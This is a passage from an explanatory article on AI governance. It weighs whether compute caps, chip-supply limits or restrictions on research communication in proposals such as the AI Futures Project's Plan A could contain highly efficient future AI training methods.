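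Forethought considers reinforcement learning for reasoning probably the largest recent advance. It suspects that this method also needs scale to work, but says there is no conclusive evidence. If it doesn't, a cap on training compute would do less to contain the next advance of that kind than the language-model experiments suggest.

The remaining worry is a method so efficient that compute limits hardly matter. In a comment on the announcement by AI Futures Project, one reader argues that Plan A fails because researchers who can keep talking freely will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader quotes the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who thinks that people will reach human-level AI by playing with toy models, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world will then be able to use the new approach. Scher and colleagues share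 the concern. They reason that much more efficient methods must be possible, because people learn from far less data than current AI models do.

No idea in the table came close to making large-scale compute unnecessary, and the ones that raised capabilities most needed a great deal of it. But all of them date from a decade when developers were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for methods that worked without large-scale compute, so the record doesn't settle whether such methods are possible.

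The AI Futures Project mainly replies that restricting what researchers may tell one another would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. The group is open to such restrictions if the political will appears and somebody can reduce this harm. It prefers openness even though it roughly estimates that about two-thirds of new algorithmic progress would then leak to secret projects, compared with 14% under the tightest security it considered. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, accepts that steady progress could eventually let a university's computers train a dangerous AI. He thinks stopping this completely might take measures that seem authoritarian, and would rather use the years before it happens to make AI safe.

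Another commenter would reverse Plan A by capping the supply of chips and letting research on methods continue, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Forethought's argument supports a chip cap, because officials would not have to recognise an idea as important as the transformer when it is published. But a cap would not protect against the efficient algorithm that worries Byrnes. A research ban might not either, since Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could develop an alternative to today's methods without intelligence agencies noticing.
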